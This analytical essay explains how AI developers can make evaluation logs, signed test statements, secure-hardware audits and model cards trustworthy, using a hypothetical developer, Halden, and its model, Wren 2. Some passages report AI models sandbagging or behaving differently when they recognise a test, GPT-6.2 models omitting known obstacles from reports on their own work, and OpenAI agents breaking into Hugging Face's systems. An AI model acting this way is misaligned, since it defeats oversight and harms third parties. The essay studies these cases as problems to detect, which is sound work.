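To tie a log to Wren 2, Halden starts by hashing the model's files with a standard function such as SHA-256. It should hash the files loaded on the test server, because the archived copy may differ from what the server is running. The scheme in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) handles this by hashing the weights once, at startup, and attaching that hash to everything the model then produces.

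Next, Halden signs the list of hashes with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with Halden's public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these signatures, developed with Google, NVIDIA and others. One signature can cover the weights, the settings files and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way. However, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step, so a company can easily skip it.

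To show that a signed model has also been tested, Halden needs an attestation, a signed statement that a particular process produced a particular result from particular inputs. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a widely used format with two main parts. The subject identifies a file by its hash, and the predicate contains a claim about that file. For test results, in-toto provides fields for the overall outcome, the configuration and the names of the tests that passed, failed or gave a warning.

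The subject of Halden's statement would be the hash of Wren 2's weights. The predicate would contain the result (988 refusals out of 1,000) and the hashes of the prompts, system prompt, filter settings, grader and full log. If someone later changed even one answer in the log, the log's hash would no longer match the one in the statement.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
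| Hash | Two files are identical | Who made them |
| Signature on the model | The holder of a key vouched for these exact files | Whether anyone tested them |
| Signed test statement | The holder of a key declared that these files got this result | Whether the declaration is true |
| Statement from secure hardware | This code gave this result on these files, if the hardware is sound | Whether the test was any good |

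A signed test statement protects mainly against mistakes and later tampering. Halden controls the pipeline that signs it, so a determined liar there could still get a false result signed.

### The model people run may not be the signed one

Many people run compressed copies of models. A developer might release weights at 16 bits each, and someone else might then store them at about 4 bits each so that the model fits on a laptop. This compression, called quantisation, changes every file, so the developer's hash and signature no longer apply to the result.

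Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could confirm that a compressed model came from the original. They examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular compressed format, 198 of which contained a usable model. To confirm a model's origin, an outsider would have to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. None of the 198 included enough information to do this. They all lacked a record of how the publisher had built the compression software, and the format has no field for it.

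In a closer study of four repositories, Liu and Tsai failed to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After supplying a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the recipe for compressing each part, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. A publisher who had saved those two details at the time could have made the check routine. This is a good reason to have software record such details during the work, because hardly anyone would remember a compiler setting months later.

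Halden's refusal score describes the 16-bit version of Wren 2. A 4-bit version needs its own safety test, even if an outsider proves that it came from the signed weights.

### Tests inside secure hardware

An outside auditor may not want to rely on Halden's signature, and Halden may not want to hand over its weights. The auditor also has a secret to protect, because Halden could train Wren 2 on the test prompts if it saw them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use secure hardware to get around this. Some modern processors can run a program in an encrypted area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. An audit of Wren 2 would go like this:

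1. The secure area starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement about the image and the key, so Halden and the auditor can both check what is running.
2. Halden encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test code and prompts. Only the secure area can decrypt them.
3. The secure area hashes everything it has received, runs the test and produces one overall score.
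4. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.

When a user later sends Wren 2 a question, the secure area can confirm that the model answering it has the same hash as the audited model.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues tested a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and had to compress it to 4 bits per weight. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80 in the secure area and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, a ratio of about 48. Most of that ratio came from using a general-purpose processor, which cost $2.61 even without the protection. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general-knowledge exam, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one.

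The hardware has improved since then. In 2025 the secure mode on graphics processors didn't work across several processors at once, which ruled out the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the connections between processors. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a live test of this approach on a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using private prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks. A second test, with Singapore's AI safety institute, used private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Google's weights and the evaluators' prompts stayed confidential.

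Everyone still has to trust the maker of the chip, and researchers have found several ways to attack secure hardware. Attestable Audits also lets only the overall score leave the secure area, so nobody can read the answers and notice if the grader misjudged them. The secure area could instead encrypt the full transcripts so that a regulator, but not Halden, could open them.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

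Halden's pipeline uses a language model to grade Wren 2's answers. In aviation, this grader would count as a tool that needs its own evidence under DO-330, and AI developers should treat it the same way. The evidence is the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless answers it does not flag. People estimate both rates by labeling a set of answers by hand and comparing their labels with the grader's.

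Suppose the grader flags 2 per cent of Wren 2's answers as harmful, with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians published in 1978:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Wren 2, this is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or about 1.3 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, roughly 13 are harmful. The grader flags ten of them, misses the rest, and wrongly flags about ten of the 987 harmless answers. So about half of its flags are false alarms, and the raw score of 2 per cent overstates how often Wren 2 gives harmful answers.

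The correction is fragile when failures are rare, because a tiny error in the specificity changes the answer completely.

| Specificity | Corrected rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 1.3% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 0% |

Halden would need many labelled answers to tell these cases apart. Suppose its staff label 100 harmful answers and 500 harmless ones, and find exactly the rates above. Under Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty, the true rate could then be anywhere from 0 to about 2.9 per cent. Even with these 600 labels, Halden couldn't be confident that Wren 2 meets its 98 per cent requirement.

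It would do better to have the same staff directly grade 600 of Wren 2's answers, chosen at random, which would give a range little more than half as wide. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that for a given number of human labels, none gave a more precise result than human grading alone. Automated grading helps most when about half of the answers are failures, which is rare in safety tests. A compromise that takes less work is for a person to read all 20 flagged answers to remove the false alarms, plus a random sample of the other 980 to look for harmful answers the grader missed.

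The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones. It still works if the new model gives fewer harmful answers, but not if they are of a new kind. If Halden labelled its answers before Wren 2 began helping with malware disguised as coursework, the grader might miss far more than 20 per cent of the new failures. Halden should therefore label fresh answers whenever it changes the grader or sees a new kind of failure.

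STREAM asks developers whether they compared the automated grader with people, and its example answer reports a correlation of about 0.8. A correlation gives readers some information about the grader, but they can't use it to correct a score for the grader's errors. Reports should give the grader's sensitivity and specificity, along with the number of human labels used to estimate each.

### What a perfect score allows

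If Wren 2 refuses all 1,000 malware prompts, its true failure rate may still be above zero. With a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so Halden would need 10,000 trials without a failure to bring it down to 0.03 per cent.

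A grader that catches only 80 per cent of failures raises the limit from 0.3 to nearly 0.4 per cent. The limit can rise much further if the answers are not independent. If Halden wrote 100 prompts and had a program reword each one ten times, the 1,000 answers may provide little more evidence than the original 100 would. In the worst case, the limit is close to 3 per cent.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had a 0.3 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, someone who sent about 230 requests would have an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A low failure rate is therefore much less reassuring about attackers who automate repeated requests than about ordinary users who ask once.

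Running the same test on every checkpoint also makes later scores less reliable. Halden's team had read the failing answers before it fixed the coursework trick, so the next version's 98.8 per cent was partly a score on questions the team had already studied. Halden should keep a separate set of prompts that the training team never sees and use it only on release candidates. The same problem is one reason to use private tests like those in *Double Blind Evals*.

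### Which tests can run on every checkpoint

The amount of human work a test needs largely determines how often a developer can run it.

| How often | Types of evaluation | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint | Fixed refusal prompts, multiple-choice questions, programming tasks with automatic checks | Computing time, and prompts that go stale |
| Some checkpoints | Long tasks with tools, attacks written by another model | Cost, crashes and graders that need checking |
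| One or two versions per release | Attacks by human experts, studies with human participants, thorough attempts to draw out the model's best performance | Skilled people and weeks of work |

A script can do part of the work of drawing out a model's best performance, such as giving the model extra attempts or a standard set of tools. But a weak score may only mean that nobody has found the right instructions yet, and finding them usually takes a person who tries something, reads the transcript and tries something else. More of this work will become automatic as models improve, although the model that searches for instructions will then need checking too.

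Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate audit checks on the model itself as the most direct evidence of danger, but also as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date. They warn that such audits may be infeasible for models that change rapidly before release, and cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. A study that takes a month to arrange would use up more than a quarter of that time.

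Developers therefore often rely on tests of an earlier version, as Anthropic did for several of its biology scores. Under STREAM, a developer that tested only an earlier or alternative version must estimate how much that version's abilities differ from the released model's to get full credit. It can base that estimate on scripted tests run on both versions.

McCaslin and colleagues point out that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher on capability tests than versions without them, perhaps because the extra training that makes a model helpful-only also damages its abilities. A developer that wants to know the worst case should test both versions.

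### A complete record of a useless test

Evaluation records support the premise that byproduct evidence is more accurate about what a developer did. Software automatically records details that people forget, such as the compiler settings that Liu and Tsai had to work out for themselves and the temperatures missing from most published results. This advantage covers only what the software can observe. An Inspect log will repeat a wrong model name, and it can't record a filter on somebody else's server.

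The more serious objection is that a perfect log may describe an uninformative test. Batzner and colleagues found an example when they reran 14 public benchmarks on three models and compared their results with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official records for Pythia, an open model, contained empty answers, each scored zero. The records were accurate, but the answers were apparently empty because of a fault in the system that ran the test. When the researchers ran Pythia themselves, it produced real answers and scored slightly better.

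An empty answer lowers the score on a reasoning test, so someone may investigate, but on a refusal test a careless grader would count it as a refusal. If Wren 2's server had failed in the same way, Halden's pipeline could have reported a 100 per cent refusal rate with a correct hash, a valid signature and even an attestation from secure hardware.

But the researchers found the fault from the stored answers. Had the official record contained only scores, Pythia would have looked bad at reasoning. The objection is right that a complete record doesn't make a test good, but it does give other people a chance to discover that the test was bad, if they open the transcripts.

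Transcripts can also help reviewers identify models that behave differently during testing. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and a model could also refuse more often because it has recognised a safety test. If Wren 2 writes "this looks like an evaluation" before refusing, a reviewer can count how often that happens and compare its answers with the ones it gives to more natural requests. If Wren 2 recognises the test but doesn't write that it has, the transcript will look normal.

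Halden can catch many uninformative tests by adding a control. The pipeline would run the same 1,000 prompts on each release candidate and on a helpful-only version of Wren 2, which should answer nearly all of them. If the helpful-only version also appears to refuse 98 per cent, something is wrong with the prompts, the grader or the server, and the candidate's score means very little.

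## Which parts of a model card can be generated

Few people outside Halden will open its logs. Most will read the model card instead, which might summarize 1,000 transcripts in one line of a table and then add a sentence that didn't come from any test, such as "Wren 2 is suitable for general use."

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards of one or two pages, covering the model's details, intended use, factors that might affect its performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They worried that a single accuracy figure could hide poor performance for some groups of people, so they wanted developers to report results for each group. At about the same time, IBM researchers proposed a similar document, the FactSheet, which borrowed from manufacturers' declarations that a product conforms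 to a standard. A FactSheet covers a whole AI service, which may combine several models, so it is closer to what developers now call a system card.

Many developers published model cards but left sections out. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues reported that, in 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, developers had filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Someone who has just trained a model can describe the training in a few minutes, but may have to investigate the model before they can describe its limitations.

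Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) give a newer count in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. To find good cards for an experiment, they took 1,000 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found that 993 had a card. Of the 926 cards in English, only 231 had at least 1,000 words of description. This measures length, not quality, but the cards of less popular models are probably even shorter.

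### What a frontier card contains now

Cards for the most capable models have the opposite problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on the model's data and training, according to its contents list. It has 23 pages on alignment (whether the model follows instructions and restrictions honestly) and 28 on whether people can monitor the model by reading its reasoning. Other chapters cover health questions, false statements and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The assessment of dangerous capabilities starts on page 71.

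Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 covers similar topics and opens with a summary of the company's conclusions about risk. In November 2025, Google split this material for Gemini 3 Pro between a short model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework.

Some model cards are incomplete without earlier ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the safety measures as "largely the same" as those in two earlier cards. A reader who wants to know which safeguards GPT-5.2 had must read all three and work out what changed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduces another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in the same way. Writing only the differences saves work and spares regular readers much repetition. For other readers, a pipeline could generate the full list of safeguards for each model, with the changes marked.

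### Three ways to fill a field

The table sorts the main fields of a model card by how much of the work software can do. "Generate" means a program can copy the value from the pipeline. "Draft and check" means a program can propose the text, but someone who knows the model has to correct it. "Judge" means a responsible person has to decide the answer and sign it.

| Field | How to fill it | Reason |
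|---|---|---|
| Version, release date and languages | Generate | The release system needs these values anyway |
| Software dependencies | Generate | Build tools list them all, and a person would miss some |
| Test scores, with settings and number of trials | Generate | Copying by hand only adds mistakes |
| Computing power and energy used | Generate | The training cluster can meter both |
| Training data | Draft and check | File lists give sources and sizes, but not what the team left out or why |
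| Changes since the last model | Draft and check | A program can list every difference, but not pick out those that matter |
| Known failures | Draft and check | A program can sort failing answers, but may misjudge how serious they are |
| Safeguards | Draft and check | Settings show that a filter is on, but not whether it covers every route to the model |
| Outside testers' findings | Draft and check | The testers have to confirm that the summary is fair and current |
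| Intended use | Judge | The same weights can serve different users |
| Whether the model has reached a danger threshold | Judge | Different tests often point in different directions |
| Adequacy of the testing | Judge | It depends on dangers that nobody has tested for |
| Acceptability of the remaining risk | Judge | Somebody has to answer for the choice |

Liang and colleagues found that the most neglected sections of model cards were environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Software can generate most of the content for environmental impact and evaluation. For example, the tool that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested on credit scoring estimated carbon emissions without anyone requesting them. A person has to write the limitations section, so automating the other two won't help fill it in.

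Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, had labelling errors like those in the Fable 5 card, including a quotation that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. One of Anthropic's corrections the next day was to a "draft and check" field, a summary of findings by the outside group Eleos AI Research. Anthropic had to revise the summary to match the latest version of the group's report. Software could have flagged the newer version, but somebody still had to read it.

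### Drafting the changes and the failures

Suppose Halden's pipeline compares Wren 2 with its predecessor, Wren 1, on 200 tests. Even if the two models were equally good at everything, about ten of the comparisons would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance. A program that wrote a sentence about each one would report changes that never happened. A program can apply a stricter statistical rule, but it may then hide a small, real decline on a very important test, so a person has to review the list of comparisons.

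Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 contains comparisons that a program could draft well, because they follow from stored results. The model gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Its election scores were also slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The reasons for a change are harder to generate automatically. OpenAI reported that it had adjusted how GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol refuse high-risk requests after finding that they resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, less well than before. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly. A pipeline would have stored the lower scores and the later change in training, but not that the scores were the reason for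 the change, unless an engineer had written it down.

A generated draft of a model card's known failures needs checking even if every sentence in it is true, because it can omit the worst failure. The final Wren 2 refused 988 of 1,000 malware requests and failed to refuse the other 12. A language model reads those 12 answers and drafts this entry: "Most failures occur when the user asks Wren 2 to repair broken code." That is correct for eight of them. But an engineer who reads the same answers finds that those eight are fragments that wouldn't run, and that one of the other four is a complete program for encrypting a company's files and demanding a ransom. The card should lead with that program because it is the worst failure, but the draft describes only the most common kind.

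### Why some fields need a name beside them

Software can't work out a model's intended use, or who should have access to it, from the weights. Anthropic, for example, sells one set of weights for two purposes. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research.

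A company can make a danger threshold mechanical, as Halden did with its limit of 15 solved tasks, but developers of frontier models rarely rely on one number. Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 didn't reach CB-2, its category for models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons, because it judged that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of the category. A program could draft the comparison between the two models, but people had to decide that those weaknesses were disqualifying. A reader who disagrees with that decision about Mythos 5.1 will also disagree with it about Opus 5.5.

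Informed readers disagree about how to interpret test results. OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology, and that Astra, but not Sol, met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz doubted that the biology rating should be "Critical" but wasn't confident that it shouldn't. The dispute over Anthropic's November card was sharper, and Mowshowitz (2026) headed one section of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". More accurate test logs wouldn't settle an argument like that, because both sides are reading the same results.

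The Opus 5.5 card also reports a choice between two harms. Anthropic temporarily set its cyber safeguards to block more than it otherwise would while it worked on reducing false alarms. The stricter setting protects against jailbreaks but hinders customers doing legitimate security work. A pipeline can measure how often the safeguards block attackers and legitimate customers, but not how many blocked customers are worth one blocked attacker. The card should make clear who made that judgment.

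The simplest way to apply the three classes is to break a card into single claims. Take the sentence "Wren 2 refused 988 of 1,000 malware requests, improved on Wren 1 and is safe for general use." The first claim should link to a log, the second to two logs and the person who checked that the tests were comparable, and the third to a named person and their reasons. In the original sentence, the reliable figure at the start makes the opinion at the end seem more authoritative.

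### Cards that came after the product

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained to TechCrunch that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying the model wasn't a frontier model.

Both companies' explanations were about whether a card was due at all, not how long it took to write, so a faster way of writing cards wouldn't have changed the answer. A rule would have helped more, for example that a card is due as soon as anyone outside the company can use the model, whatever the company calls the release.

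In a third case, OpenAI did publish the evidence, but only after the change. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) followed on 27 October and compared the update with the 15 August version. More than 170 mental health experts had helped with the work, and OpenAI reported that undesirable responses had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent. By those figures the update was a clear improvement, so the 24-day delay probably did little harm. But outsiders couldn't check that in the meantime, and an update that made matters worse could have reached users in the same way.

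A pipeline could have published the scores on the day of the update if the tests were ready. They may not have been, since OpenAI had said in the original GPT-5 card that it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. A pipeline can't run a test that people are still designing, but it could publish a note that the test isn't ready.

A card that reaches customers on time can also be too late for other people affected by the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section on internal deployment, because OpenAI had already been using the models itself. If a model can do damage while the developer's own staff are using it, the first card is needed by the day internal use begins. That card would be short and mostly generated, and the company might show it only to a regulator. Before it launched Astra, OpenAI published an update on its safety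 preparations, but it left the details of its testing for the system card "at launch".

### Cards written by language models

Toma and colleagues measured how well a language model can write a card from the files that accompany a model. Their program, MCGenie, generated cards for 48 popular models that already had good cards written by people, using material such as each model's research paper, configuration files and tokenizer settings. They then checked the generated cards for accuracy.

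Twenty-six of the 48 generated cards were entirely correct. The other 22 typically had one inaccurate section or subsection each. The errors came mainly from speculation and from citations that didn't support the text. The generated cards differed most from the originals in sections that require interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations.

Even one wrong section matters, because a reader doesn't know which section it is. If Halden published generated cards for ten models at this error rate, it should expect four or five to contain a mistake, and it would have to check all ten to find them.

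The experiment probably overstates how well the method would work for most models, because Toma and colleagues chose models with unusually long, detailed documentation. It may also understate what current language models can do, since they have improved quickly. In a companion test, Toma and colleagues used a Gemini model from January 2025 to rearrange existing cards into a standard layout, and a newer one would probably make fewer slips. Even that model did quite well. They split each original card into separate facts, 69 for a typical card, and looked for each one in the new version. The median loss was 4.5 per cent, or about three facts per card. Losing a warning not to use the model for medical advice would matter much more than losing the size of the vocabulary.

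Of the inputs, research papers contributed most to the quality of the generated cards, while configuration and tokenizer files made hardly any difference. The program was therefore mainly repackaging what people had already written about the model. The files that development produces automatically, the closest thing in the experiment to byproduct evidence, couldn't support a card by themselves. A frontier developer stores far more than a configuration file, so its pipeline could fill in more fields. But if nobody has written down why the team made its choices, a language model has no source for that explanation and is most likely to speculate.

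Automatic scoring can miss such errors. Toma and colleagues found that their generated cards had an average similarity of about 0.9 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, but high similarity can hide a wrong fact. *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) describes a language model that was answering questions about mBART, a translation model. It said mBART had been tested on the dataset WMT-14, when researchers had used four others, WMT-16 to WMT-19. Measures that count matching words gave the answer credit for "WMT", and only a human expert marked it wrong. Automatic scoring could likewise miss the difference between "refuses 98.6 per cent" and "refuses 96.8 per cent" in a safety card.

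Generated cards should be compared with cards written by hand, since people make mistakes too. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) compared the two for 50 models. The human-written cards often scored higher for accuracy and for the quality of their references, although many were incomplete. The result is old by now, but developers still have to choose between a full card with some invented content and a reliable card with gaps. For safety documents, gaps are better because readers can see what is missing.

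*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which automatic probes check a company's settings and store the results as short statements, such as whether a control exists and is switched on. A language model then turns those statements, rather than papers or slide decks, into "board-grade compliance narratives". The system also scans the company's logs for unregistered AI services, which would help with the list of products that use a model, a field that people often get wrong.

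Generating text from stored results is much safer than generating it from general knowledge, which is how the language model in AIReg-Bench produced documentation for imaginary systems. But the text can still mislead if the inputs are incomplete. Bandara and colleagues describe the inputs as "passed control assertions". If that means the language model receives only the results of successful checks, its narrative will contain no failures, even if it reports those results accurately. A board could read about 40 working controls and not learn that ten others had failed. The probes also never collect source code or the content of prompts, which protects customers' privacy but leaves the language model unable to detect when a check has tested the wrong thing.

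A model that writes a model card may also leave out problems it knows about. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. This fault is serious in a model card, because if a test of Wren 2 crashed halfway through, the card needs to disclose that half the test is missing.

Halden can get most of the benefit with less risk by not letting language models write the numbers. A simple program would insert every figure from the logs and print "not available" where there was no result. A language model would draft only the text between the figures, using all the results, including those from failed and abandoned runs. Then a second program would split the draft into single facts, as Toma and colleagues did, and reject any without a link to a log or a named person. An engineer would still have to read what remained,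 which is a lot on a 300-page card, so making the card shorter would help.

### What the law requires

Laws now require developers of the most capable models to publish this information. In the EU, companies can follow the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet duties in the AI Act that began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The state laws place their heaviest duties on large developers, which in California and New York means those with annual revenue above $500 million.

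| Duty | When | Generate | Draft and check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: model documentation | From release, then kept current | Size, types of input and output, computing power, energy | Origin of the training data | Intended and acceptable uses |
| EU code: safety report to the AI Office, for models that pose systemic risk | Normally by release | Test results | Descriptions of risks and safeguards | Why the remaining risk is acceptable |
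| SB 53: public transparency report | By the time of deployment | Release date, languages, types of output | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Intended uses and restrictions |
| SB 53 and RAISE: incident reports | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Times, versions and logs | Account of what happened | Whether the event counts as a critical safety incident |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315: published safety framework | Before the developer needs to apply it | Dates and earlier versions | Changes since the last version | Thresholds and what to do when a model crosses them |
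| SB 315: independent audit | Every year from 2028 | Records for the auditor | The company's account of what it did | The auditor's conclusions |

Every row has something in the last column, so no company can meet these duties with a pipeline alone. The EU code is the most explicit about this. It requires a company to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and which foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer true. Those conditions could serve as the list of assumptions that a dynamic safety case monitors.

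The deadlines matter most for incidents. A company with 72 hours to report can't spend two days finding out which version was running. With stored records, it can look up the version immediately and use the time to decide how serious the incident was.

SB 53 allows a developer to include the required information in a system card. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer would probably find it hard to defend an unchecked summary by a language model as reasonable, because published tests show how often such summaries contain errors.

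The audits in Illinois may improve record-keeping more than any of the publication rules, because an auditor can ask for the run that produced a figure. A company can write a persuasive card from collected results, and most readers have no way to check it against the underlying runs.

### The man who wrote the reports

David Robinson, whose resignation from OpenAI came up at the start, knew this process well. He spent three and a half years at the company and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, and a week later he told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

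Robinson objected to how OpenAI handles safety, not to its paperwork. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's quotations from his essay, reports his argument that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He also wrote that at OpenAI he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely".

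OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The shelved launch supports this, and the company had also stopped training its most advanced models. Both actions are also consistent with Robinson's account. He objected to how OpenAI finds errors, and a company that works by trial and error will still stop when it finds one.

Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy sprinting that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes, let alone make them. Twelve launches in three and a half years is one every three and a half months on average. If software had collected the scores and drafted the comparisons, they could have spent more of each interval on the fields that need judgement. The team might also have seen bad results weeks earlier, when changing the model was still easier than delaying its launch.

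A quicker report wouldn't have changed what the tests could measure or brought in colleagues from aviation, who might have asked for different tests. Robinson called the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse". A pipeline would run a coarse test on every checkpoint and report the result to one decimal place, but that wouldn't make the test more precise.

The incident Robinson stressed most was also largely outside the reports' scope. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later tested its safeguards against the same situation and concluded that those on its public products would have prevented the break-in, so the agents were evidently running without them. A system card mainly describes the product customers get, so even a flawless card published on time could have missed a danger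 elsewhere in the company. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the section on internal deployment is at most a page long.

Bot Mutiny reported that by early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching 50 petabytes of records of its agents' work for unintended activity. Those records were produced as the agents worked, so they would probably pass two of the three tests for byproduct evidence. But nobody had connected them to a claim that a program could check each night, such as "our agents stay within the systems we assign them". A reporting process that began with that claim might have caught the first intrusion before others followed.

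Robinson concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside the company. Customers, regulators and courts can only respond to what they can see, so better model cards would help them. The cards would help most if they included the results that nearly stopped a launch, but a company in a hurry has the least reason to publish those.

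## What a recorded approval proves

Some fields of Wren 2's model card need a named person's judgement, which Halden records as an approval. The safety lead presses a button on the release page, and the pipeline stores "approved" with a name and a time. A regulator who reads that record later might assume that the safety lead studied the evidence and found it good enough, but the safety lead could also have pressed the button in a hurry.

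An approval may show that the approver had the authority to decide, that they acted, that they saw particular evidence, and that they judged it sufficient.

| What the approval may show | What software can store | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The approver's role and permissions at that moment | The software may let people approve things that company policy reserves for someone else |
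| Action | A login confirmed by touching a security key, the decision and the time | Without the key, an AI agent working in the approver's account could have pressed the button |
| Sight of the evidence | Which files the approver opened, and for how long | The approver may not have read an open file, or may have read a copy elsewhere |
| Judgement that it was enough | The reasons the approver gave | The reasons may be stock phrases or a language model's draft |

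A recorded approval may not show which rules authorized it, because policies change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July. An April record that read "approved under the Responsible Scaling Policy" could refer to any of three versions. The standard for approval has changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations alone.

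File logs are better for showing that someone didn't look at the evidence than for showing that they did. If the safety lead never opened the 12 answers in which Wren 2 failed to refuse, they probably didn't consider those answers when giving approval. But the safety lead may not have read the answers even if they were on screen for 20 minutes.

The written reasons are the only direct sign of judgement, and their value varies a great deal. "Results reviewed, risk acceptable" would fit any model. Suppose the safety lead writes this instead: "I read all 12 failures. One is a working ransomware program. The output filter blocked it in 20 attempts out of 20, so I accept it for the chat product, where the filter is always on." A reader now has good reason to think that the safety lead saw the transcripts, and can also argue with the conclusion, because 20 blocked attempts are still compatible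 with a filter that fails about 14 per cent of the time. A language model could have drafted those sentences too, but they contain claims that someone can check.

### An approval that can lapse

A useful record identifies what the person approved and when the approval stops being valid. Halden's might look like this:

| Field | Entry for Wren 2 |
|---|---|
| System | Hashes of the weights, system prompt and filter settings |
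| Evidence | Hash of the folder holding the refusal test, the 50-task test and the expert study |
| Scope | Public chat product, without tools |
| Approver | Name, role and version of the release policy |
| Decision | Approved with conditions |
| Reasons | The safety lead's account of the 12 failures |
| Dissent | A tester wants the ransomware failure fixed before launch, and the safety lead has answered in writing |
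| Conditions | Output filter stays on, and weekly refusal score stays at 98 per cent or more |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or on any change to the system or the evidence |
| Workload | 35 minutes on this decision, and 14 decisions that day |

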